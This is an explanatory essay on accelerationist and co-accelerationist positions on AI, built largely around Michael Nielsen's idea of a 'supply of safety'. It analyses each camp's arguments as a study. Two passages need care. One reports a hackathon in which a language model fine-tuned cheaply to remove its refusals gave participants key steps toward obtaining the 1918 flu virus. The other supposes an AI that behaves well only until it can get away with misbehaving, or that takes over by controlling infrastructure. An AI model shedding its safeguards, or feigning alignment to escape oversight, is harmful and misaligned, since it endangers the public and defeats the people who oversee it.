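# Accelerationist and Co-accelerationist Positions on AI: Whether to Build Up the Safety That Markets Do Not Supply

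## What the disagreement is about

Accelerationists, decelerationists and co-accelerationists disagree about how fast people should develop artificial intelligence (AI) and whether societies should build up the kinds of safety that companies will not sell. Accelerationists want AI to become more capable as fast as possible. They see little need for extra safety work or regulation because they expect markets and use to make AI safe. Decelerationists think the risk is grave enough that developers should slow or stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms able humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Co-accelerationists also want more capable AI, but they think safety has to grow along with capability and that companies left to themselves will supply only part of that safety.

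The physicist Michael Nielsen named the co-accelerationist position. He wrote a book on neural networks and took part in the founding meeting of the AI company OpenAI in 2015, then decided to stop working on neural networks. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) sets out the position and much of its vocabulary. Nielsen is a party to the dispute, and some of his terms favor his side. For instance, the phrase "supply of safety" suggests that the supply might run short.

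### Capability and superintelligence

Capability means what an AI system can do, whether helpful or harmful, and the same ability often allows both. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of virus design. Some gene therapies use viruses to deliver their treatment, so their developers want to control how a virus evades the immune system and how far it spreads. Anyone who has that control can often use it to make a virus more dangerous.

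Nielsen defines superintelligence more fully, as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He leaves out tasks where "better" has no clear meaning, and tasks such as noughts and crosses where people are already close to the best possible play. The definition covers only performance, so the system need not have aims of its own or work like today's language models. In 2024 he guessed, with low confidence, that superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away.

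Progress since then has been fast. As of February 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle, and more than a billion people use it. This is still short of superintelligence in Nielsen's sense, which requires such performance across nearly everything people do with their minds. But some worrying abilities do not require superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards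 to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Faster progress also leaves governments less time to wait for evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

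### The supply of safety

The supply of safety is the total protection against harm that a society's firms, laws, norms and technologies provide. Nielsen grants that treating safety as a quantity sounds odd, but he defends the usage because it lets people ask whether their institutions produce too little safety or too much, and why. That seems fair, but nobody has a unit for the total, so when co-accelerationists ask for "sufficient" safety, they are asking for a judgement that others may dispute.

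Market-supplied safety is safety that companies provide because it serves their short- or medium-term commercial interest. Non-market safety is safety that is not in their short-term commercial interest to supply. Nielsen's example is seat belts, because many carmakers opposed seat belt laws for a long time. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, so whether a protection is "non-market" depends on the seller's interest, regardless of who benefits. The example is thin, because Nielsen gives it one sentence and no source, and a firm can oppose a law that requires it to fit seat belts while being willing to sell them.

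These definitions have two features that cause trouble if overlooked. First, they overlap. A protection that becomes profitable after several years is market-supplied under Nielsen's 2026 wording, which includes medium-term interests, but non-market under his 2024 wording, which mentions only the short term. Second, a protection can move from one category to the other. Once a law requires every carmaker to fit seat belts, fitting them is in each carmaker's interest. Nielsen makes the general point that people can change a market so that it provides what it formerly left out.

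In AI, the division between safety that markets supply and safety they do not is close to the division between technical alignment and protection outside the AI system. Technical alignment is work on a system itself so that it does what its users and society intend. Nielsen believes that nearly all the technical alignment done at the leading companies also serves their business, since customers want systems that behave well. He compares protection outside the system to fire safety, for which people rely on building materials, fire codes and alarms rather than trying to make matches that cannot start a fire. One of the main disputes between the camps is how far markets can be trusted to pay for the equivalents in AI.

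### Two rough pictures

Nielsen frames the problem with two curves, sketched without data, of how technology and danger have changed together. He calls such drawings heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models.

Nielsen describes one danger as the democratising of Armageddon. As people understand the world better, they build more powerful tools, which let individuals and small groups do more good and more harm. So far the harm has been limited. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people, an atrocity but no threat to humanity. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone in the 1980s and 1990s, but failed. Nielsen thinks that developing such weapons is probably far easier now. If tools keep becoming more powerful, a few people with ordinary means will eventually be able to do catastrophic damage. Superintelligence could make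 this happen sooner by speeding up science as a whole, and it could also become a threat in its own right. Nielsen is mainly concerned with how much power such a system confers, because even an obedient system would be dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

Nielsen names the other sketch, with deliberate exaggeration, after the campfire song "Kumbaya". Over the past four centuries, technology has given individuals enormous power, yet violence between people has fallen and most people have become much safer. A common explanation is that cooperation, shared norms and institutions grew faster than the dangers did. One mechanism is what Nielsen calls the safety loop, in which people notice a harm, find its cause and put a protection in place. On this view, individuals may be able to do far more harm in principle than before, but the harm they can do in practice has stayed roughly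 level.

The two sketches are compatible. The Armageddon curve shows the power to destroy, and the Kumbaya curve shows how much of that power remains after a society's protections take effect. The gap between the curves is the supply of safety. Accelerationists and co-accelerationists disagree about whether that gap will keep growing fast enough.

History supports the Kumbaya picture up to a point. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) writes that he grew up expecting disasters such as overpopulation, acid rain and the loss of the ozone layer. He notes that many of the direst predictions did not come true, in several cases because people acted. Still, a falling rate of violence is weak evidence about the worst case. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but according to Nielsen, a single individual's choice prevented a full-scale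 nuclear exchange on at least two occasions. A long run of good years would be likely if the protections were strong, but it would also happen quite often if they were poor and people were lucky.

### Recipes for ruin

The line that the Armageddon curve might cross is called a recipe for ruin, a cheap, simple procedure by which an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen introduced the idea by imagining that he could ask an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe by which a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, could build a device that destroys the world without arousing suspicion. He illustrates it with ice-nine, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is solid at room temperature and turns any ordinary water it touches into more of itself, so one crystal dropped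 in the sea would freeze the oceans.

Nobody knows of a real recipe for ruin. The oracle is useful because it separates two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether such a recipe exists, which depends on physics and on what people can already make, not on AI. The second is whether a superintelligence could find it. Someone may answer yes to the first and no to the second. Whether a procedure is a recipe for ruin also depends on the circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to a population that is already immune, so a procedure that is a recipe for ruin in one decade may be only a nuisance in another. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" only if it would be extremely hard to defend against, whatever people had prepared.

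In his later writing, Nielsen replaces the sharp category with a scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" concerns, roughly, whether some technology exists that would by default ruin the civilisation that discovers it. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. On his account, the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026 bioengineering had plausibly given smaller actors the means to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources.

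People's intuitions about how dangerous superintelligence would be differ widely. Nielsen suspects this is largely due to training, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much remains to be discovered in matter that many economists lack. There is little hard evidence to bring these intuitions closer. In 2023 Nielsen judged that the arguments on both sides were not very good, and gave reasons why they may stay that way. Anyone who proved the danger by describing a workable recipe for disaster would create that danger. And any route to disaster that a person can describe in detail is, by definition, one that did not need a superintelligence to discover it.

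### Three camps

Two questions are enough to place the camps. Is the risk grave? And can safety keep up with capability?

| Camp | Is the risk grave? | Can safety keep up? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | No, or only slightly | Yes, mostly without special effort | Develop capability as fast as possible |
| Decelerationist | Yes | No, or not at anything like the present pace | Slow or stop the development of superintelligence |
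| Co-accelerationist | Yes | Yes, but only with a large and deliberate effort, above all on non-market safety | Develop both, and keep safety sufficient |

In Nielsen's description, many accelerationists treat the growth of safety as close to inevitable, so they do not worry about who produces it, while some decelerationists see little anyone can do about the danger except slow down or reverse the growth of understanding. He thinks it too simple to assign the Kumbaya picture to accelerationists and the Armageddon picture to decelerationists. Co-accelerationists accept both pictures. They think the safety of the past few centuries took work to achieve, and they expect superintelligence to turn out very badly without enormous further effort.

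The two questions are related. An accelerationist may call the risk slight because safety has kept up before, and then the whole disagreement with a co-accelerationist is about the second column. Co-accelerationists and decelerationists are also closer than the table suggests. Nielsen's formula is to develop both safety and capabilities, on condition that safety stays well enough supplied. Someone who accepts that condition and concludes that safety is falling behind has a reason to hold capabilities back. Nielsen observes that in the short term many of the best actions are the same whether one hopes to reach a world with superintelligence safely or to avoid building it.

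### The labels

When Nielsen wrote in 2024, "accel" and "decel" were already in use, as were "techno-optimist" for an accel and "doomer" for a decel. "Accelerationist" has an older history outside this debate, and Nielsen applies it to the philosopher Nick Land, who was writing in the 1990s. Nielsen coined "coceleration", with "cocelerationist" for the person, and "co-accelerationist" is the same word spelled out. He meant "coceleration" as a verb form of differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces that idea to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and explains it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that enhance safety. A related label is d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses it for his programme to speed up technologies that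 favour defence and do not centralise power.

In a footnote Nielsen warns that such terms, including his own "coceleration", are partly "rallying points" for people who want the same future. What people want then influences what they believe, and some who claim to argue for the common good are arguing for their own interests. He says accelerationists deny existential risk (the risk of a disaster that could kill every human being) and likens them to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. Few accelerationists would accept that description. He concedes that his portraits of the camps are caricatures of loose, fast-changing movements, and that what was true of them in 2024 might be false a year later. He came to the subject as a decelerationist by instinct, and by the end of the 2024 essay he called coceleration only a possible option worth working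 out in detail.

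## The accelerationist case

Accelerationists give different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting speed, most of which appear in three sets of writings. The earliest set comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The podcast Bankless identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI startup Extropic. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) gave the movement a philosophy that starts from physics.

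Marc Andreessen led the team behind Mosaic, the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that ran on many kinds of computer (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023), and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Four months later, he extended its case from AI to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023).

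The most recent of these writings comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Its founders had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI, and Fortune quoted a campaigner for a pause who called one of them a traitor over the move. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people can speed up full automation or wait for others to achieve it, but cannot prevent it. Most of these writers stand to gain from fast progress, and the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement. These interests are a reason to check the writers' premises carefully, but they do not show that any premise is false.

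### Markets as a form of intelligence

The e/acc notes begin with a thermodynamic theory, taken from the physicist Jeremy England, that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn more of it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Beff Jezos and bayeslord treat life, evolution and intelligence as successive cases of this tendency, and extend it to firms and states. They argue that firms and states compete for resources, that resources flow to the ones that prove useful, and that capitalism as a whole therefore works like an intelligence that keeps discovering what succeeds.

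Accelerationists also draw on population genetics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection as the claim that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Similarly, they argue, competition can spread better ways of handling a new technology only if companies try different ones. Regulators reduce this variance by imposing one approach on everybody. They also work from simplified models of an economy they can observe only in part, and when the people at the top are corrupt, nothing below them corrects the problem.

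This is a better argument for experimentation than for speed. Fitness here means success at growing, so the theorem predicts that the fastest-growing companies will spread. Those companies will also be the safest only if unsafe conduct slows growth. Variety is useful as long as a failed experiment ruins only the company that tried it. If one company's failure could release a recipe for ruin, more variety would mean more chances of catastrophe.

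The physics cannot justify the movement's values either. Beff Jezos and bayeslord want to follow what they call the "will of the universe", but the fact that nature tends toward something is not by itself a reason to promote it. A reader commenting on the notes made this point by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body would return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The case for decentralised markets does not depend on the physics. Andreessen bases it on Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central planner can collect it.

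### What delay costs

Andreessen's main argument for speed is that delay costs wealth and lives. He holds that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he argues, only technology can keep growth going. AI matters most to him because he regards it as a universal problem solver. He expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he calls the deaths caused by holding it back "a form of murder". Barnett and colleagues also point to cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive now.

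The word "murder" is stronger than the argument supports. A regulator who holds up a new drug for testing also lets some patients die whom the drug would have saved, but few people call that murder, because testing prevents deaths too. The argument therefore works only if speed saves more people than it endangers. It also assumes that faster AI research would lead to faster cures. Nielsen reports the objection that science is often limited more by slow observation than by intelligence, although he expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks. Some medical benefits also come from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and slowing the most powerful general-purpose systems need not slow these specialised ones.

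### Denying the risk and accepting it

Accelerationists disagree about whether rapid AI development could cause large-scale harm. Andreessen denies that AI itself threatens humanity. He describes it as a computer program that people own and control, and according to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he calls the idea that it might kill everyone a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. This argument has some force against the fear that AI will turn on its makers, but less against Nielsen's worry about power in the wrong hands, because a program can make a terrorist more capable without having any motives.

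Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reports that Andreessen grants AI will help people do harm and proposes using AI for defence. That brings him closer to co-accelerationists than his rhetoric suggests. He and they still disagree about whether that defence will appear without deliberate funding.

Other accelerationists accept that advanced AI might kill everyone and still favour speed. They are answering Bostrom's argument that humanity's future could contain so many people, perhaps 10^23, that even a small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs any harm from delay. They reply that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build anything, whereas AI systems that did so would still exist and might build a large civilisation of their own. In that case the catastrophe would kill eight billion people but would not prevent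 a large future civilisation, and they argue that people should weigh those deaths against the billions of lives that AI could save or improve.

If the reply succeeds, the case for delay can no longer rest on an astronomical number, but that does not show that speed is better. With eight billion lives at stake, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and it takes formal models of delay and risk to judge whether earlier cures would save more people than that. The reply also assumes that a civilisation of machines would be worth having, which might be false if the machines felt nothing. Beff Jezos and bayeslord dismiss that worry by arguing that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence. They also say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, whereas Andreessen insists that the machines work for people.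 Accelerationists could therefore disagree about whether a future without humans would be a success or a disaster.

### Customers and courts

Many accelerationists expect companies to make AI safe because unsafe products lose money. Andreessen calls this market discipline, meaning that when buyers stay away, the seller either changes or goes out of business. A company that expects lawsuits also has a reason to fix a fault before release. Nielsen himself gives a good example, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets.

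For this to work, people who are harmed have to notice the harm, trace it to a company, and be able to leave or sue. The company also has to be able to pay. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is no greater for a disaster ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt it. The camps disagree about how far AI markets meet these conditions, which is an empirical question. In a discussion under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one commenter placed the main divide between those who think markets inherently align AI and those who do not.

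Relying on courts also limits what an accelerationist can consistently ask of politicians. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht (2026) criticises accelerationist politics from a pro-technology position and describes a call for "deployment-focused regulation" in Illinois as code for liability shields. A company with such a shield has less reason to fear the courts, so anyone who supports the shield has to rely more on customers.

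### Learning by use

Accelerationists also argue that people learn to make a technology safe by building and using it. Nobody can list a new machine's faults in advance, so the quickest way to find and fix them is to use it. Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically, and he lists problems that technology solved after they arose, such as pandemics, which he says led to vaccines. He attacks the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. In his view, the principle stopped civilian nuclear power and would have prevented virtually all progress since the discovery of fire.

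Nielsen concedes that "just-in-time safety", though frightening, has been "wildly successful through history", and that societies can seldom foresee in detail how they will make something safe. He also sees a kind of hubris in pessimism, because people mistake not knowing a solution for there being none.

The record supports learning by use when the early failures are small enough to survive. Castle Bravo, a US thermonuclear test in 1954, shows how much that condition matters. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because lithium-7, which they had thought inert, reacted and added to the blast. The fallout killed people, but physicists were able to learn from the error how lithium-7 behaves in a bomb. In 1946, physicists had asked whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life. They had to answer that by calculation, because nobody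 would have been left to learn from a failed test.

The argument also leaves open the question of pace. People learn from one generation of systems only if they have time to find its faults before the next arrives. An accelerationist can answer that AI speeds up the search for faults too, and Nielsen expects AI to supply more and more of the safety. But he has doubts about the rest of the work, because new threats often call for a coordinated response from a whole society, and institutions change more slowly than technology.

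### Rivals

Accelerationists also argue that if the cautious do not build advanced AI, someone else will. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Andreessen's view that the greatest risk is China winning dominance in AI, and Guzman reports that Andreessen sums up his preferred strategy as "We win, they lose". In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that liberal democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. Barnett and colleagues argue on economic grounds that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world.

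The argument assumes that the rival can build the technology, will do so whatever others do, and would use it worse. Nielsen disputes the second assumption. He complains that people spend ten minutes thinking about how China might slow down, find the problem hard, and conclude that safety is a waste of time, although they would never give up on building AI so easily. China banned leaded petrol without foreign threats, because the ban served its own interests. If superintelligence endangers civilisation, China has a similar reason for caution.

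Leaded petrol is a weak comparison, though. Drivers could switch to unleaded fuel, and no country lost military power by banning leaded petrol. A government that gives up superintelligence has no substitute, and it has to trust that others are giving it up too. So the accelerationist is right that restraint is much harder here, but the argument needs restraint to be certain to fail, and the difficulty doesn't prove that. Even if all its premises are true, the argument only supports staying ahead of a rival, and a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety.

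### Is the path fixed?

Barnett and colleagues make a broader claim, which does not depend on who the rivals are. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies arrive and roughly in what order, so restraint changes only when a technology arrives and who develops it first. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

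Much of the accelerationists' evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. AI seems to fit the pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. They also point to societies that developed in similar ways without contact. When Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, currency, a tax bureaucracy and standing armies.

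People do sometimes give up a technology, but accelerationists argue that the best-known cases don't show that AI can be stopped. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. US controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Restraint on human cloning has held, but cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. Accelerationists expect every ban on a technology that offers large, quick gains to fail eventually, and AI offers gains in almost every kind of work.

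Nielsen used to sympathise with this view but now rejects it because of the size of the "technology tree", the set of all possible technologies and the dependencies among them. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with their complexity. A strand of DNA 100 letters long can take about 10^60 forms. Every civilisation may find fire, the wheel and the computer, which lie near the bottom of the tree. Nielsen argues that nobody will ever invent most of the possible technologies higher up, so institutions and ideas affect which parts people explore. He adds that preventing a whole line of research is probably easier than preventing a single discovery within it.

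Inventors search the tree where the rewards are, so a large enough reward can draw them all to the same branch, however many branches there are. This is the best answer open to Barnett and colleagues, and it is strongest for AI itself, which many companies and governments want. Nielsen expects that once someone has built a superintelligence, others will soon be able to build one more cheaply. His reply is more convincing about what comes afterwards, such as which discoveries people use AI to look for and whether a protection exists before the danger it guards against.

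The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Lists of simultaneous discoveries include only things that somebody discovered, so they cannot show how many possible technologies everyone passed over. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and Nielsen notes that the existing nuclear powers still control bomb material fairly well. The Aztecs had no iron weapons or gunpowder when they faced Cortés in 1519, a lag that was small on a scale of 10,000 years but mattered a great deal to them.

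Others have attacked the determinism itself. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects it and argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* grants that humanity is not very coordinated today, but says the Mechanize authors ignore the possibility of it becoming so and then choosing its route. A more damaging criticism comes from *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author is a self-described technodeterminist and shares much of their outlook. It observes that the Mechanize authors argue at length that full automation will come but hardly argue that it will be good.

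The case for speed depends on the second claim, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. Even someone who thinks automation is inevitable can therefore ask whether it would be safer if it arrived later. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss catastrophic risk in their essay. Not all accelerationists share their determinism. Andreessen closes his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's statement that the future is "open, not predetermined".

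### The charge of free-riding

Nielsen accuses many accelerationists of free-riding on safety, which means benefiting from it while leaving others to provide it. He writes that he saw some celebrate when OpenAI's safety team fell apart in 2024.

Accelerationists could reply with a figure from Andreessen's manifesto. It cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. The other 98% goes to everyone else, so one could say that the public is free-riding on inventors. But the figure measures benefits and doesn't show who bears the harm. It may even support Nielsen's argument, because companies have too little reason to invent protections against engineered viruses if they also keep only a small share of the value.

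A better reply is that people who build things pay for safety indirectly. As Andreessen says, markets create the wealth that societies use to fund research, welfare and defence, and many protections, including vaccines, were once new capabilities. A baker who pays taxes is not free-riding on the fire brigade. Nielsen would accept part of this, since he sees both safety and capability as products of ingenuity. But the reply is open only to accelerationists who support the taxes, laws and institutions that provide safety. Andreessen lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, which makes it harder for him to rely on other people's safety work.

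The two men also disagree about what made people safe. Andreessen borrows the economist David Friedman's idea that people do things for others out of love, for money or because they are forced to, and concludes that societies should rely on money because love does not scale. Nielsen replies that norms of friendliness and cooperation among strangers did scale, and that the hopes in Andreessen's manifesto depend on them.

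### The politics of 2025 and 2026

In the United States, accelerationists turned these ideas into a political programme whose central demand was that government should not interfere with AI. States had begun to pass AI laws, so accelerationists sought pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. At first they wanted what Leicht calls "empty" pre-emption, a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Later they spoke of a national framework, while the White House repeatedly pressed state legislatures not to pass AI bills. By about April 2026, 15 months after the presidential inauguration, Leicht judged the result a draw, because accelerationists had not won a moratorium and their opponents had not won substantive regulation. Leicht thought this was a poor result for a movement whose allies held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

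The accelerationists tried to influence elections mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates). It hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against a few candidates and so made others in Congress wary of opposing the industry. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who was responsible for the state's moderate AI safety law. According to Leicht, the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought in donations. Leicht also warned that Bores might well lose and that people would dispute what the spending had achieved, but thought this was already a failure because the strategy depended on fear.

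Leicht's deeper objection is that stalling keeps accelerationists from shaping the rules that will eventually come. Accelerationists cannot propose a good policy while arguing that none is needed, so after a serious incident politicians would turn to plans that other people wrote. Leicht considers such an incident likely enough to plan for. Capabilities usually become widely available about nine months after the leading systems have them, and without minimal rules the least careful companies would keep causing harms that turn the public against AI. By the 2028 presidential primaries, populists in both parties would be campaigning against the technology, and moderates would have no record to defend. These are one commentator's forecasts, supported by little polling or other data. They still deserve some weight because Leicht wants the pro-technology side to survive.

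The movement showed signs of changing course. OpenAI had published an industrial policy blueprint that combined minimal guardrails with measures to help society withstand rapid AI progress. Leicht thought it could be the basis for a better accelerationism, but he also suspected it was only for show, since the movement's lobbyists were still fighting state safety bills. Andreessen's firm was also still promoting the older message. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation about the manifesto.

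Leicht urged accelerationists to support a federal law after the 2026 midterm elections with an active labour policy and some third-party oversight, and to spend their money on moderates who could defend it. This is a step towards the co-accelerationist position, though Leicht argued for it mostly on political grounds, saying that voters will not tolerate rapid progress unless someone visibly manages the risks. Leicht also wanted accelerationists to work out how a moderate should answer a rival in a primary debate who calls for a pause because AI threatens American lives and jobs, and admitted to not knowing the answer.

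## The co-accelerationist case

Leicht wants accelerationists to take risk seriously because voters will insist on it. Nielsen's reasons concern technology itself and would hold even if no voter cared. He worked them out in his 2024 essay after what he describes as a personal crisis, in which he began to doubt whether he should be doing science.

1. Deep understanding of nature serves good and harmful ends alike, so people cannot have the benefits without also gaining the means to do harm.
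2. Superintelligence would speed up the growth of that understanding, and with it the discovery of dangerous technologies, probably including recipes for ruin.
3. The danger comes from the power that such a system confers. It remains even if the system does exactly what its users want.
4. Markets supply only part of the protection that people will need.
5. Safety comes from ingenuity, just as capability does, so people can produce more of it if they set out to.
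6. Societies should therefore develop both, on condition that safety stays sufficient.

A decelerationist could accept the argument up to the claim about ingenuity, which reflects Nielsen's optimism. Most accelerationists would object earlier, to the claim about markets.

### Useful and dangerous knowledge

Nielsen (2025) notes in *ASI existential risk* that quantum mechanics made much of modern molecular biology, medicine and electronics possible but also led to nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the bomb. The harm was also hard to foresee. William Leahy, an admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote more generally in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".

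Nielsen's virus example from 2026 assumes that control over nature works like a dial that people can turn either way. He calls this a heuristic and concedes that it does not fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that either sustains itself or does not. He also leaves open whether deeper understanding tends to bring more good or more harm. The premise is therefore a reason to expect dangerous knowledge along with useful knowledge, but it does not show that defences will fail to keep up with the danger.

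Nielsen gives less argument for the claim about speed, although it matters more. He asks readers to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would hasten the discovery of recipes for ruin, including some that nobody could defend against. He tells readers who can't grant this that the rest will hold little interest for them. His best supporting point, made in 2026, is that "a very slow-moving species" discovered all the threats known today. A system that searched ten or a hundred times faster would find more of whatever threats remain, but nobody knows how many there are.

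### Why obedience is not enough

Nielsen argues that technical alignment does not remove the danger, because he expects less well-behaved systems to follow soon after the aligned ones. Part of his evidence is a hackathon run by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group. Participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus by putting openly malicious questions to two versions of the language model Llama-2-70B. The original mostly refused. The other, trained further to remove its refusals, gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. The extra training cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen notes that participants could have found the information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly.

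Nielsen adds the case of Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. Its makers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect people. But they warned that further training might undo this. Companies that develop gene therapies have a commercial reason to do that training, because they need viruses that infect human cells.

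In both cases the makers had released the model itself, so outsiders could retrain it. A company that keeps its model secret can prevent that, at least for a while. Nielsen thinks secrecy would not delay it for long. GPT-3 seemed huge and expensive in 2020, and four years later many freely available models were far better. His argument is persuasive over a decade but less so over a year or two, which might be long enough to put some protections in place.

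Nielsen also thinks work on alignment brings superintelligence closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers more like the ones those people prefer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began developing the method in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous sums of money and many talented people into the AI race. Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but does harm if the swimmer trains nothing else. He believes many of the people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he adds that he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

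The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because it shows that one alignment method made products more attractive, but not how long the race would have taken to start without it. Alignment also matters more than Nielsen allows if the machines themselves might take over. They might not need a new weapon to do it. If people had put enough robots and infrastructure under the machines' control, the machines could cut off food and power. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, raised a related case in which a single superintelligence becomes so dominant that everything depends on its goals.

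Nielsen replied that alignment is still only a means to safety, and that companies will probably always supply plenty of alignment. But customers reward the good behaviour they can see, so a system that behaved well only until it could get away with behaving badly would sell as well as one that was really aligned. Commercial demand therefore does not guarantee the part of alignment that matters most in Byrnes's case.

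### Buying protection

Fire is the clearest example of Nielsen's hope that people can produce more safety. Nielsen reports that in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and lost about $55 billion to fire, together roughly 1.9% of the economy. Most of the protection is built into buildings, where people hardly notice it. So a rich society can spend a great deal on safety that match manufacturers would not supply. But those defences took millennia to develop, and one person can still start a fire that does billions of dollars of damage.

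### The sufficiency condition

The last step of the argument allows people to keep building capability only while safety stays sufficient. Without that condition, the position would be accelerationism with a larger safety budget. When safety falls behind, people can add more of it or hold capability back. Laws, treaties and buildings take years to change, so holding back is often the only thing they can do quickly. A co-accelerationist who finds that safety is insufficient therefore has to support slowing down.

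Nielsen thinks societies supply too little non-market safety, but the condition may still hold today, because a society can have less protection than it should and still have enough to survive its current AI systems. Judging the future is harder. If a protection takes ten years to build, people have to decide now whether it will be enough for the systems of ten years from now, which by Nielsen's 2024 guess could include superintelligence.

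Nielsen does not say who should make this judgement, or how. He mentions the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treatments, as the kind of measure that might help. But health economists can observe the illnesses they study, and nobody has observed the catastrophe at issue here. Climate policy shows how hard the task is even with better data. Carbon dioxide emissions can be measured, yet the Obama administration put the damage from one tonne at roughly $50, the first Trump administration at less than $10, and the Biden administration at over $200.

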